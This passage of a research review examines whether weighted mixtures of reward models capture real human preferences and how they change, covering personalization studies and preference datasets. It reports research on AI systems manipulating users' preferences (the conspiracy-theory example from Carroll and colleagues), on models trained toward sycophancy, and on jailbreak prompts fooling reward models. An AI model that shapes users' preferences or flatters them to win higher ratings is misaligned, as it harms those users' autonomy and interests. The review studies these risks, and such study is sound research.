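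Monat gives an example with three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The most expensive car is the best on everything except price, but the cheapest car scores 10 out of 10 on price and wins by 7.0 to 3.0. A sensible buyer would not give up so much to save $200. With weights fully adjusted for the range of values, price has a weight of 0.18 and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights, price has a weight of 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

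Monat attributes the problem more to the scales than to the people. Monat thinks people have a stable sense of how much price matters in general, and that the analyst should score the options on a scale that runs between the best and worst prices the buyer can imagine. Some evidence conflicts with this view, since one of the reviewed experiments found that people did change their weights when the range of rents on offer changed.

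A survey can't determine the value of $\alpha$. If users say that harmlessness accounts for 70% of what matters to them, they haven't said how many points of helpfulness they would give up for a point on a reward model's harmlessness scale. Normalizing the scores doesn't solve this, because the same 0.7 then implies a different trade-off in each dataset.

This problem affects real policies too. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the United States now ranks candidates for lung transplants by a weighted sum of patient attributes and is considering the same for hearts. Current approaches set the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the importance of two criteria at a time. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights set this way respond significantly less to an attribute's range than swing or trade-off weights do.

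Inferring weights from choices is safer than asking people for them. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias when they estimated weights by regression than when participants stated them as ratios.

### Testing a set of choices

Whether any weights fit a person's choices is a question of geometry. For choice $i$, let $d_i$ be the list of reward gaps, one per criterion, between the chosen answer and the rejected one. Weights $w$ reproduce all the choices exactly when

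$$w \cdot d_i > 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

For any weights to fit, all the gaps must lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, and the weights then point at right angles to that plane. Each choice rules out half of the possible directions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses this to find weights for a reward function by asking for one comparison at a time. The weights that agree with all the answers so far form a polytope, a region with flat sides. If that region is empty, no weights fit. A standard linear program can check this in well under a second for thousands of choices.

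With two criteria, the choice on each contested pair requires $\alpha$ to be above or below that pair's threshold $\alpha^*$. Some set of weights fits all the choices if the highest lower limit on $\alpha$ is below the lowest upper limit.

If no non-negative weights fit a person's choices, this can always be proved using only addition. The proof is a selection of those choices, with repeats if necessary, for which the chosen answers' scores on each criterion add up to no more than the rejected answers' scores.

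Passing the test is only informative if there are many more choices than criteria. Suppose somebody chooses between answers by flipping a coin, and we look for weights on the 19 ArmoRM scores, positive or negative, that reproduce those choices. We can almost always fit 19 choices perfectly, and we still have a 50% chance with 38. Failing the test can also mean little, because one careless click can rule out every set of weights. For real people, a better measure is how often the best weights predict choices on new pairs, compared with how often the same people repeat their own answers.

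### A limit on harm

Consider a user with a simple rule. If either answer scores below 0.3 on harmlessness, the user takes the more harmless one. Otherwise the user takes the more helpful one. Writing the scores as (helpfulness, harmlessness), the rule gives these two choices:

| Chosen | Rejected | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.35) | (0.9, 0.25) | $0.10\,w_2 > 0.7\,w_1$, so $w_2 > 7\,w_1$ |
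| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.9) | $0.1\,w_1 > 0.4\,w_2$, so $w_2 < \tfrac14\, w_1$ |

The first choice requires harmlessness to count for more than seven times as much as helpfulness, and the second requires it to count for less than a quarter as much. If $\alpha$ is the weight on helpfulness, it would have to be below 0.125 for the first choice and above 0.8 for the second. Adding the scores also shows that no positive weights fit both choices. The chosen answers add up to (0.8, 0.85) and the rejected ones to (1.4, 1.15), so the rejected pair has the higher total under any positive weights.

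The user is consistent, because the rule puts all answers in a clear order. It ranks those above the limit first, by helpfulness, and then those below it, by harmlessness.

An overall measure of how well weights fit this user could easily hide the problem. If the scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed weights, with about 0.45 on helpfulness, would still agree with the rule on 81% of random pairs. But the user has a limit for the sake of pairs where only one answer falls below it, and in those pairs the fitted weights would pick the one below the limit 11% of the time.

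For *Llama 2* (2023), an open-weight chat model, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model struggled with both. In reinforcement learning, Meta used one of the two scores for each answer instead of adding them. An answer received its safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the prompt was marked as risky, and its helpfulness score otherwise.

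Weights can describe the limit after all if the experimenter first bends the harmlessness score:

$$V = r_1 + M \min(r_2 - 0.3,\; 0)$$

Harmlessness now makes no difference above 0.3, and each hundredth of a point below 0.3 lowers the score by $M/100$. If the scores have two decimal places and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, any $M$ above 100 reproduces the rule, apart from ties. This is a sum of the kind Debreu studied, so the original mixture failed only because it was linear in harmlessness. With unlimited decimal places, even this score fails, because below 0.3 the smallest difference in harmlessness matters more to the user than any difference in helpfulness, and no finite $M$ can reproduce that.

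*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* defends linear rewards in the same way, by putting any nonlinearity in the features being summed. This defence is fair when designers build the features for that purpose, but in a reweighting experiment the features are whatever scores the reward models return.

The bend also matters for simulating a change in preferences. Suppose the user becomes more tolerant and lowers the limit from 0.3 to 0.2. With evenly spread scores, this flips 7.5% of the labels, all on contested pairs where the less harmless answer scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Some of these pairs have very large gaps in helpfulness. Pairs with both answers above 0.3 keep their labels, whereas lowering the weight on harmlessness in an ordinary mixture would flip labels across the whole range. A model that adapts well to one change might therefore adapt badly to the other.

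### Why weights work for averages

The case for weights is much stronger when the user cares about a model's average scores rather than each answer. Suppose one model averages $a$ on the criteria and another averages $b$. Using the first model for a random share $p$ of conversations and the second for the rest gives an average of $p\,a + (1-p)\,b$. By varying $p$, a developer can reach every point on the line segment between $a$ and $b$, so the set of attainable averages is convex.

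A point is efficient if no attainable model does better on one average without doing worse on another. Because the set has no dents, a straight line can be drawn through any efficient point with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights under which the point is optimal. Every efficient trade-off between averages therefore maximises some weighted sum, even if the user describes it as a limit, such as "as helpful as possible with an average harmlessness of at least 0.7".

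The weights don't always identify a single trade-off. In the earlier example of three emotion models, A averaged 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear, and B averaged 0.45 and 0.6. Someone who wants as much anger as possible with an average fear score of 0.7 should use each model half the time. The matching weight on anger is 0.44, but at that weight A alone and B alone score just as well as the mixture.

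Heart transplants are a good example of preferences about averages. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare policies on six criteria for the whole system, including the one-year survival rate on the waiting list, the life years gained per donor heart and the average distance a heart travels. Their algorithm chose each comparison based on the person's previous answers and needed about 40 comparisons per person. Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, and each then answered ten more comparisons as a test.

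Each participant's fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those the participant had called too close to call. Most of the errors were on close decisions. When Zilberstein and colleagues did not count predictions that were wrong by less than 0.1 on the fitted utility scale as errors, the 80.0% rose to 93.6%.

They also checked whether language models, which aren't restricted to a weighted sum, could predict the answers better. For the thirteen participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, the fitted weights predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly. Language models that saw the earlier choices and the explanations got between 65% and 73% right. When the models were also given the fitted weights, the best result was 79.2%.

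This supports weighted sums for such decisions, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. A prompted language model is also a weak baseline, and a fitted model with limits or curves would be a better one. The 80% figure doesn't show whether weights can describe what people care about, because the user with a strict limit on harm would produce nearly the same figure even though no weights are right for that user. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how often participants change their answer when they see the same comparison twice.

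The convexity argument fails when a rule applies to each answer individually. Suppose two models are equally helpful and both average 0.5 on harmlessness, but the first always scores 0.5 while the second scores 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The two models have the same average score under any set of weights, but the user with a limit of 0.3 would reject half of the second model's answers and none of the first's. Preference pairs also compare individual answers, so the DPO labels follow the user's rule for each answer, regardless of the averages.

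An experimenter can bring the limit back into the sum, but only if they know where it is, by adding a third component that is 1 if an answer breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. The average of this component is the share of answers that break the limit, so for any efficient trade-off involving this share, some weight will reach it.

### Fitting weights to individual people

Several groups have fitted weighted sums to individuals without deciding on the criteria in advance. They assume that person $u$ has the reward

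$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where, as in the method of Bose and colleagues, everyone shares the learned features $\phi$ and only the weights $w_u$ are personal. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls this the standard model in research on personalisation.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found little benefit from using more than about six features. They also asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each, and used these to estimate each volunteer's weights. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between a standard GPT-4o answer and one adapted to their weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

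That is encouraging, but the volunteers never compared their own adapted answers with answers adapted to someone else, so part of the gain could come from changes that almost everybody likes. The features also came from synthetic data in which language models simulated the users. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that their method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which most datasets don't have.

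Bose and colleagues chose how many features to use, from 2 to 50, by testing on held-out data. Their 71% accuracy for new users in PRISM, compared with 61% for one model shared by everyone, now looks unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the published code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore contained stray brackets and quotation marks, and a model could spot them without learning anything about preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy in their own run fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. They report that Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published numbers.

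Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods under the same conditions in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for people not in the training data. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, and VRF, Lee and colleagues' own method, both use weighted sums of learned features. PAL scores an answer by its distance from a person's ideal point, and VPL feeds a code for the person into a neural network, so neither is limited to a weighted sum.

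| Dataset | One shared model | LoRe | VRF | PAL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, "very diverse" (simulated users) | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Reddit summaries (real annotators) | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| PRISM (real users) | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 58.8 |

The simulated users in PersonalLLM are weighted sums, and VRF beats the shared model by 4.6 points on them. With real people, its lead is 2.0 points on the summaries and 1.4 on PRISM, where the results varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs. The two more flexible methods do no better than the best weighted sum. This doesn't show that people's preferences are linear, because a flexible model needs more data to outperform a simple one, and PRISM users had fewer than six conversations each on average.

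*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* shows the same limitation more clearly. Its 500 new users were synthetic and chose by a weighted sum, so a linear model should be expected to predict their choices best. With ten comparisons from each user, the paper's linear model predicted about 70% of their choices and clearly beat two neural networks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

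Shenfeld and colleagues also compared weighted sums with PAL and VPL, using language models to play users with two traits each. After five answers from a new user, weighted sums and VPL did about equally well, winning 77% and 78% of comparisons against unpersonalised responses. After 20 answers, weighted sums won 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. These users, too, were designed to have simple preferences.

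### Do personal weights predict anything?

To test the personal part of the weights separately, Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a term that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then measured how much accuracy dropped when they set all the deviations to zero. They used data from PRISM and from 200 people in Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Those 200 people had a median of 225 comparisons each.

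On Community Alignment, the full model predicted 67% of new choices, three points more than the reward model it was built on. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and looking only at people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For new people, estimating personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the weights mostly fitted noise. LoRe overfitted badly in the same test, reproducing 99.5% of the choices it was trained on and about 61% of new ones, which is expected when a model has enough features to fit almost any set of answers.

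A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal weights. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial people who liked some qualities of an answer and disliked others. On this data, a person's own fitted weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's, while on the real data the difference was about zero. They also planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and the method detected them. Personal weights predicted 88% of choices correctly, and shared weights predicted 57%.

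Preferences in Community Alignment vary widely, but fixed personal weights on Eldagla and colleagues' features don't capture that variation in a way that predicts new choices. The differences may be too small or too noisy, or people's priorities may depend on the prompt, which a single set of weights can't represent. Limits like the one on harm could also contribute, but nobody has tested for them in these datasets. The result comes from a single underlying reward model, and Eldagla and colleagues say they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

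### Features without names

Even a perfect fit with learned features would not show that people weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The features are whatever numbers best predict the choices, and they aren't unique. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w_u \cdot \phi = (R^{-1} w_u) \cdot (R^{\top} \phi),$$

so a completely different set of features, with different weights, predicts exactly the same choices. A weight of 0.8 on the third feature has no meaning of its own, unless the method adds restrictions that single out one set.

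Researchers usually name features after finding them. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits they had built into the data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead starts with reasons for choices, uses language models to condense them into a few named dimensions with a description of each end, and then finds the part of a model's internal representation that corresponds to each dimension. This should make it easier for users to check what their weights refer to.

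The names of qualities can also be unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, using identical prompts, and measured the direction that separated the two texts in the reward model's representation. If both models' texts differed in the same quality, the directions should match, with a cosine near 1. The cosine was 0.95 for creativity and 0.76 for confidence, but −0.25 for repetition, even though both sets of repetition texts looked right on inspection. The same person could therefore appear to like or dislike repetition, depending on which language model wrote the examples.

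## Do real changes in preference look like changes of weight?

Reweighting treats a group of users as one person with one set of priorities, then changes those priorities. Real users form a *population mixture*, in which different people hold different rewards. Even if a weighted sum fits each person's choices perfectly, there may be no weighted sum that fits the group's choices. Users can also change in ways that don't involve their priorities.

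### A changed population

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of people judge answers by $r_1$ alone and everyone else judges by $r_2$ alone. The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first of two answers is

$$\alpha\,\sigma(d_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(d_2),$$

while one person who holds the mixture reward prefers it with probability $\sigma\big(\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha) d_2\big)$.

Let $\alpha = 0.7$, $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = -6$. In the larger group, 73% of people pick the first answer. In the smaller group almost nobody does, so about 51% of all choices favour it. The gap under the mixture reward is 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1, so the first answer wins only 25% of the time. The results differ because each member of the smaller group can reject the first answer only once, however strongly they dislike it, while the weighted sum counts the full strength of their dislike.

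The last column of the table gives the weight on $r_1$ at which the mixture reward would match the population's choices.

| Gap on $r_1$ | Gap on $r_2$ | Population, 70% hold $r_1$ | Mixture reward, $\alpha = 0.7$ | Weight that matches the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 51% | 25% | 0.86 |
| 1 | −1 | 59% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 6 | −1 | 78% | 98% | 0.32 |

No single weight reproduces this population's choices, because on some pairs it chooses like a person who cares mostly about $r_1$, and on others like a person who cares mostly about $r_2$.

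The difference is largest when everyone always picks the higher-scoring answer. The majority then follows the larger group on every contested pair, so its choice reverses on all of them if the share of people who hold $r_1$ falls from 80% to 20%. When the components are uncorrelated, that is half of all pairs, while moving the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 reverses only 34% of all pairs. But if experimenters sample labels from raw scores between 0 and 1, as they may have done in the emotion test, the two formulas never differ by more than one percentage point.

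Work on robust DPO is often motivated by a change of population. Xu and colleagues give the example of a training population that mostly holds one preference model and a test population that holds another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds selection bias to the usual reasons, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the distance a Wasserstein method uses may not match what people consider similar. The experiments, however, change a weight inside one reward. This matches a change of population only at weights of 0 and 1, where everybody holds the same component. Jian and Yang separate changed preferences from changes in prompts and data groups, but their category of "conditional preference shift" covers both new people and new priorities.

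### What a model learns from a mixed crowd

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was using.

If a share $\alpha$ of people hold $r_1$ and the rest hold $r_2$, their average reward is the mixture reward $r_\alpha$. Labeling data with $r_\alpha$ therefore simulates the group's average satisfaction, whereas real preference data record its members' votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how options rank by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

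They also work out what ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovers instead. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 70%, so the trained reward puts B above A although most people prefer A. Removing C from the data would put A first, even though nobody's priorities had changed.

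Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Say 80% of students lose 1 point from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points (the numbers are invented). The average student gains 1.2 points, but most students vote against answers that mention the grant, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

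Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested hidden context on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They trained reward models on the comparisons judged for helpfulness, on those judged for harmlessness, and on both. They gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%.

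To address this, they trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The range is wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the failure rate to 13.4% in the best version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, versus 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. In a reweighting experiment, all the training labels come from a single reward, so a method never has to deal with this kind of conflict.

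### Do groups weigh the same things differently?

Safety ratings are a useful starting point because every rater judges the same criterion. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million ratings by people of varied backgrounds, covering 1,340 conversations. According to *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, 173 people from the United States and India rated the 990 conversations in the larger part of the dataset, with an average of 72 responses per question. One question is whether the chatbot's last reply is unsafe for any reason.

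If two people disagree about that, the obvious explanation is that they see different things as unsafe. In a reweighting experiment, this would mean they have different versions of $r_2$, and changing its weight can't turn one into the other. Someone defending the view that preferences differ in their weights could reply that "unsafe" covers violence, bias and misinformation, and that people weigh these differently.

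*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) gives some support for that reply. It measures how closely each group's ratings follow the severity of a violation. Latinx raters were the least responsive ethnic group for sexual content and East Asian raters for violent content, while Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive for bias. If groups differed only in how much weight they put on a single harmlessness score, the same group should be the least responsive for every type of violation. Weights might describe the pattern if sexual content, violence and bias had separate scores, but most reweighting experiments use only two components in total.

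Demographic groups may also be the wrong units. In one regression in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), which covers 1,416 raters and 66 items, a score for survival versus self-expression values predicted how severe a harm seemed. The differences by ethnicity and gender were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect of that value score also depended on a second score, for traditional versus secular values, so even a model that used value scores would miss this interaction if it only added their separate effects.

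In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and could ask about anything. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since the ranking of the top ten also changed across random samples of 100 participants.

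The ranking also depended on the topic. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 did the reverse. People may weigh criteria differently when the subject is abortion than when it is a recipe, or the models may be better at different subjects. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them in general. These ratings correlated only weakly with what they later said had mattered in a particular conversation. Topic-dependent weights could explain this, though Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task could too.

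Participants still differed when their prompts were nearly identical. One cluster of prompts, written by seven religious and seven irreligious participants, asked whether God exists. It is hard to see how any weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness would capture what divides those two groups.

Zhang and colleagues studied such divisions directly for Community Alignment. Participants chose among answers written to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. To represent their choices with weights, an experimenter would need a component for tradition, with a negative weight for some people. A convex mixture doesn't allow negative weights, but the experimenter could include "traditional" and "secular" as two separate components.

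The candidate answers may not show these differences at all. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained no answer reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting survival values, in 60–80% of cases. Models trained on such sets barely learned either preference. When one model wrote all four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, models fine-tuned on them reached win rates of about 70–90% against the original model. Reweighting experiments usually use answers sampled independently from one small model, so their pairs probably contain few conflicts between such values, whatever the weights.

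*PLURAL* is another source of value conflicts. It has roughly 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries, based on a survey of national values that a language model turned into realistic scenarios. The examples preserve the survey's differences between countries, but the people surveyed never saw the answers in them.

### What separate datasets reward

Weights work better as a description of whole datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5–10 plain-language concepts, such as using headers and several paragraphs, accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. A later version of the work, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if all the answers in a dataset are equally polite, its labels can't show whether the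 annotators value politeness.

Datasets seem to differ on whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that annotators in the English part of Community Alignment were close to indifferent: the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. But in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 PRISM participants back to judge new models and found a preference for sycophancy. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and three other traits.

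A weight near zero in one dataset and a positive weight in the other would describe this difference but not explain it. The Community Alignment annotators received training and compared deliberately varied answers, while the PRISM-X participants held their own conversations with each model. The two measures of agreement also differ.

### Do people's weights change over time?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure changing weights. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The analysis included 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of child dependants.

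Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these an average of 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less their models agreed.

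Some participants came to rely on fewer features, which is consistent with some weights falling to zero. Others seemed to answer more or less at random. But the study could hardly have found anything except new weights or noise, because the patients had no qualities beyond those eight features. Sixty choices are also few for estimating eight weights, so part of the apparent shift must be estimation error.

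People report less change when they describe their preferences in their own words. The PRISM-X participants returned after nearly two years, during which the share of them who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. When they were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though seeing it may have nudged them to agree. Nearly half made edits, mostly small. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. That looks more like a new concern for some people than a shift of weight between two old ones.

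Chen and colleagues found that votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena became harsher, which is yet another kind of change. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers if neither meets some standard, and otherwise picks the better one. A rising standard produces more rejections, but in a mixture reward it is a constant that cancels out of every reward gap. The ranking was also stable in 2024, which is evidence against a large change of weights, though changes that helped some stronger models and hurt others could cancel in the average.

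Sometimes people revise a score because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often changed their ratings after acting on a model's answer, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Someone who discovers that a recipe doesn't work gives it a lower score for correctness, but may care about correctness as much as before.

The purpose of a request matters too. *DRACULA* (2026) examines which actions people want a research assistant to take when it writes a report. Their repeated choices only partly matched their earlier ones, with an F1 score of 0.672 (1 is a perfect match). One user first asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, then dropped it when reading the report alone. In a dataset that didn't record the audience, this would look like a change of mind.

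### When the model changes the user

In every reweighting experiment, the experimenter picks the evaluation weights, and the model's outputs cannot affect them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when a system can change the preferences of the person it serves.

In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and he values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, its best strategy over more than two steps is always to expose him. If it maximises satisfaction of his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences keeps showing him the theories, even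 if he would otherwise have lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining an AI system's goal. Each one either encourages influence that seems wrong or makes the system so cautious that it does nothing in many situations.

The same problem can arise with two weighted criteria. Suppose assistant X averages 0.8 on truthfulness and 0.3 on agreeableness, assistant Y averages 0.5 and 0.9, and users begin with weights of 0.8 on truthfulness and 0.2 on agreeableness. X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.58. If using Y for months lowers its users' weight on truthfulness to 0.3, they will rate Y at 0.78, while X's users, whose weights haven't changed, still rate X at 0.70. Y's users are now more satisfied than X's, although Y is the worse assistant by their original weights. A sweep that applies the same weights to both assistants would not show this effect.

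It is unclear how often this happens, but some of the conditions for it exist. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on participants' preferences made models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and people rewarded both traits. In the earlier four-week chatbot study by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded with exposure, so influence doesn't always make people want more of what they get.

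### Which labels can reveal the cause

Changing the weights flips labels only on contested pairs, and if the weight on $r_1$ falls, every flip is from the answer $r_1$ favours to the one $r_2$ favours. Other kinds of preference change can break one or both of these rules.

| What changes | Can unanimous pairs flip? | Can contested pairs flip in both directions? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, equally for all prompts | No | No |
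| The shares of people who hold $r_1$ and $r_2$ | No | No |
| The weights, differently for each topic | No | Yes |
| The standard an answer must reach | No | No |
| People gain a new concern | Yes | Yes |
| People read a criterion differently | Yes | Yes |
| Random error | Yes | Yes |

In the table, a flip is a change in which answer a person, or the majority of a population, is more likely to choose. The exception is random error, which changes individual labels.

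A new concern acts like a third component $r_3$ whose weight rises from 0 to $\gamma$. If the old mixture favours the first answer by $d_\alpha$ and the new concern favours the second, so that $d_3$ is negative, the label flips once

$$\gamma > \frac{d_\alpha}{d_\alpha - d_3}.$$

For the grieving user who wants a reply that draws on faith, $r_3$ might measure whether the answer mentions religion. If $d_\alpha = 0.5$ and $d_3 = -1$, a weight of one third on $r_3$ is enough to cancel the first answer's lead, even if that answer is both more helpful and more harmless.

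### A test on two real groups

These patterns suggest a way to find out how realistic reweighting is. The experimenter needs two groups of people who judged the same answers.

1. Score every answer with the component reward models, and set aside some of the prompts.
2. On the remaining prompts, fit non-negative weights to each group's choices, along with a temperature for how consistently the group chooses.
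3. On the prompts set aside, use the two sets of weights to predict where the groups will disagree and by how much.
4. Count how much of the actual disagreement falls on unanimous pairs, and how many contested pairs flip in the wrong direction.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the shares of the two groups that prefer the first answer on pair $i$, and let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the difference that the weights predict. The share of the disagreement that the weights explain is

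$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i)^2}{\sum_i \Delta_i^2},$$

after subtracting the part of each sum that chance would produce.

That correction matters a great deal, because with five people per group and opinion evenly split, chance alone gives $\Delta_i$ a standard deviation of 0.32. If the true differences were typically 0.2, noise would add two and a half times as much to the denominator as real disagreement. Thousands of pairs would still allow a useful estimate. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so it could support the test if enough of those annotators come from each group.

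Another limit is that people are inconsistent. In PRISM-X, participants rated four models and then ranked them in the same session, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The experimenter should therefore split one group at random and run the same analysis on the two halves. Any disagreement between the halves on unanimous pairs is noise. Simulating two groups with known weights would also help check that the method attributes nearly all of the disagreement to the weights when it should.

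The result means little unless the number of components is small. With all 19 of ArmoRM's scores, there would be hardly any pairs on which every score agreed, and some set of weights could explain almost any disagreement. A second fit should treat each group as a mixture of people with different rewards, since a single set of weights per group may not describe either group well.

No published study seems to have run this test. Eldagla and colleagues come closest, but they fitted weights on learned features to individuals, not groups, and those personal weights didn't improve predictions. They also fitted a shared direction to each dataset. The PRISM direction predicted PRISM choices better than the unadjusted reward model (63.3% against 59.0%), but did worse than the unadjusted model on Community Alignment. The preferences that participants share in one dataset evidently don't carry over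 fully to the other. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the people.

### Is an unrealistic test still useful?

Researchers can reasonably reply that reweighting can expose a weak method even if it doesn't resemble real changes in preference. It changes only the balance between two known criteria, while the prompts, the answers and the meaning of each criterion stay the same. A method that fails under this change is unlikely to work when people also develop new concerns.

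This argument works better for failures than for successes, and only if the change is of a plausible size. A complete reversal of priorities may be far larger than any change users go through in two years, and failing that test could be an acceptable tradeoff for serving current users well. Passing is also weak evidence, because a method could handle every flip on contested pairs and still have no protection against flips on unanimous ones.

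Most of the missing changes are easy to add to a gold-reward experiment. An experimenter can label each pair with one randomly chosen component to simulate a mixed population, or leave a third component out of the training labels and add it at evaluation. Xu and colleagues did something close to the second when they scored models on ArmoRM objectives that were not used in training. Replacing the harmlessness model with one trained on other people's safety ratings would simulate a criterion that the new users interpret differently. Simulating the model's influence on preferences takes more work, because the evaluation weights have to change in response to what the model writes over many conversations.
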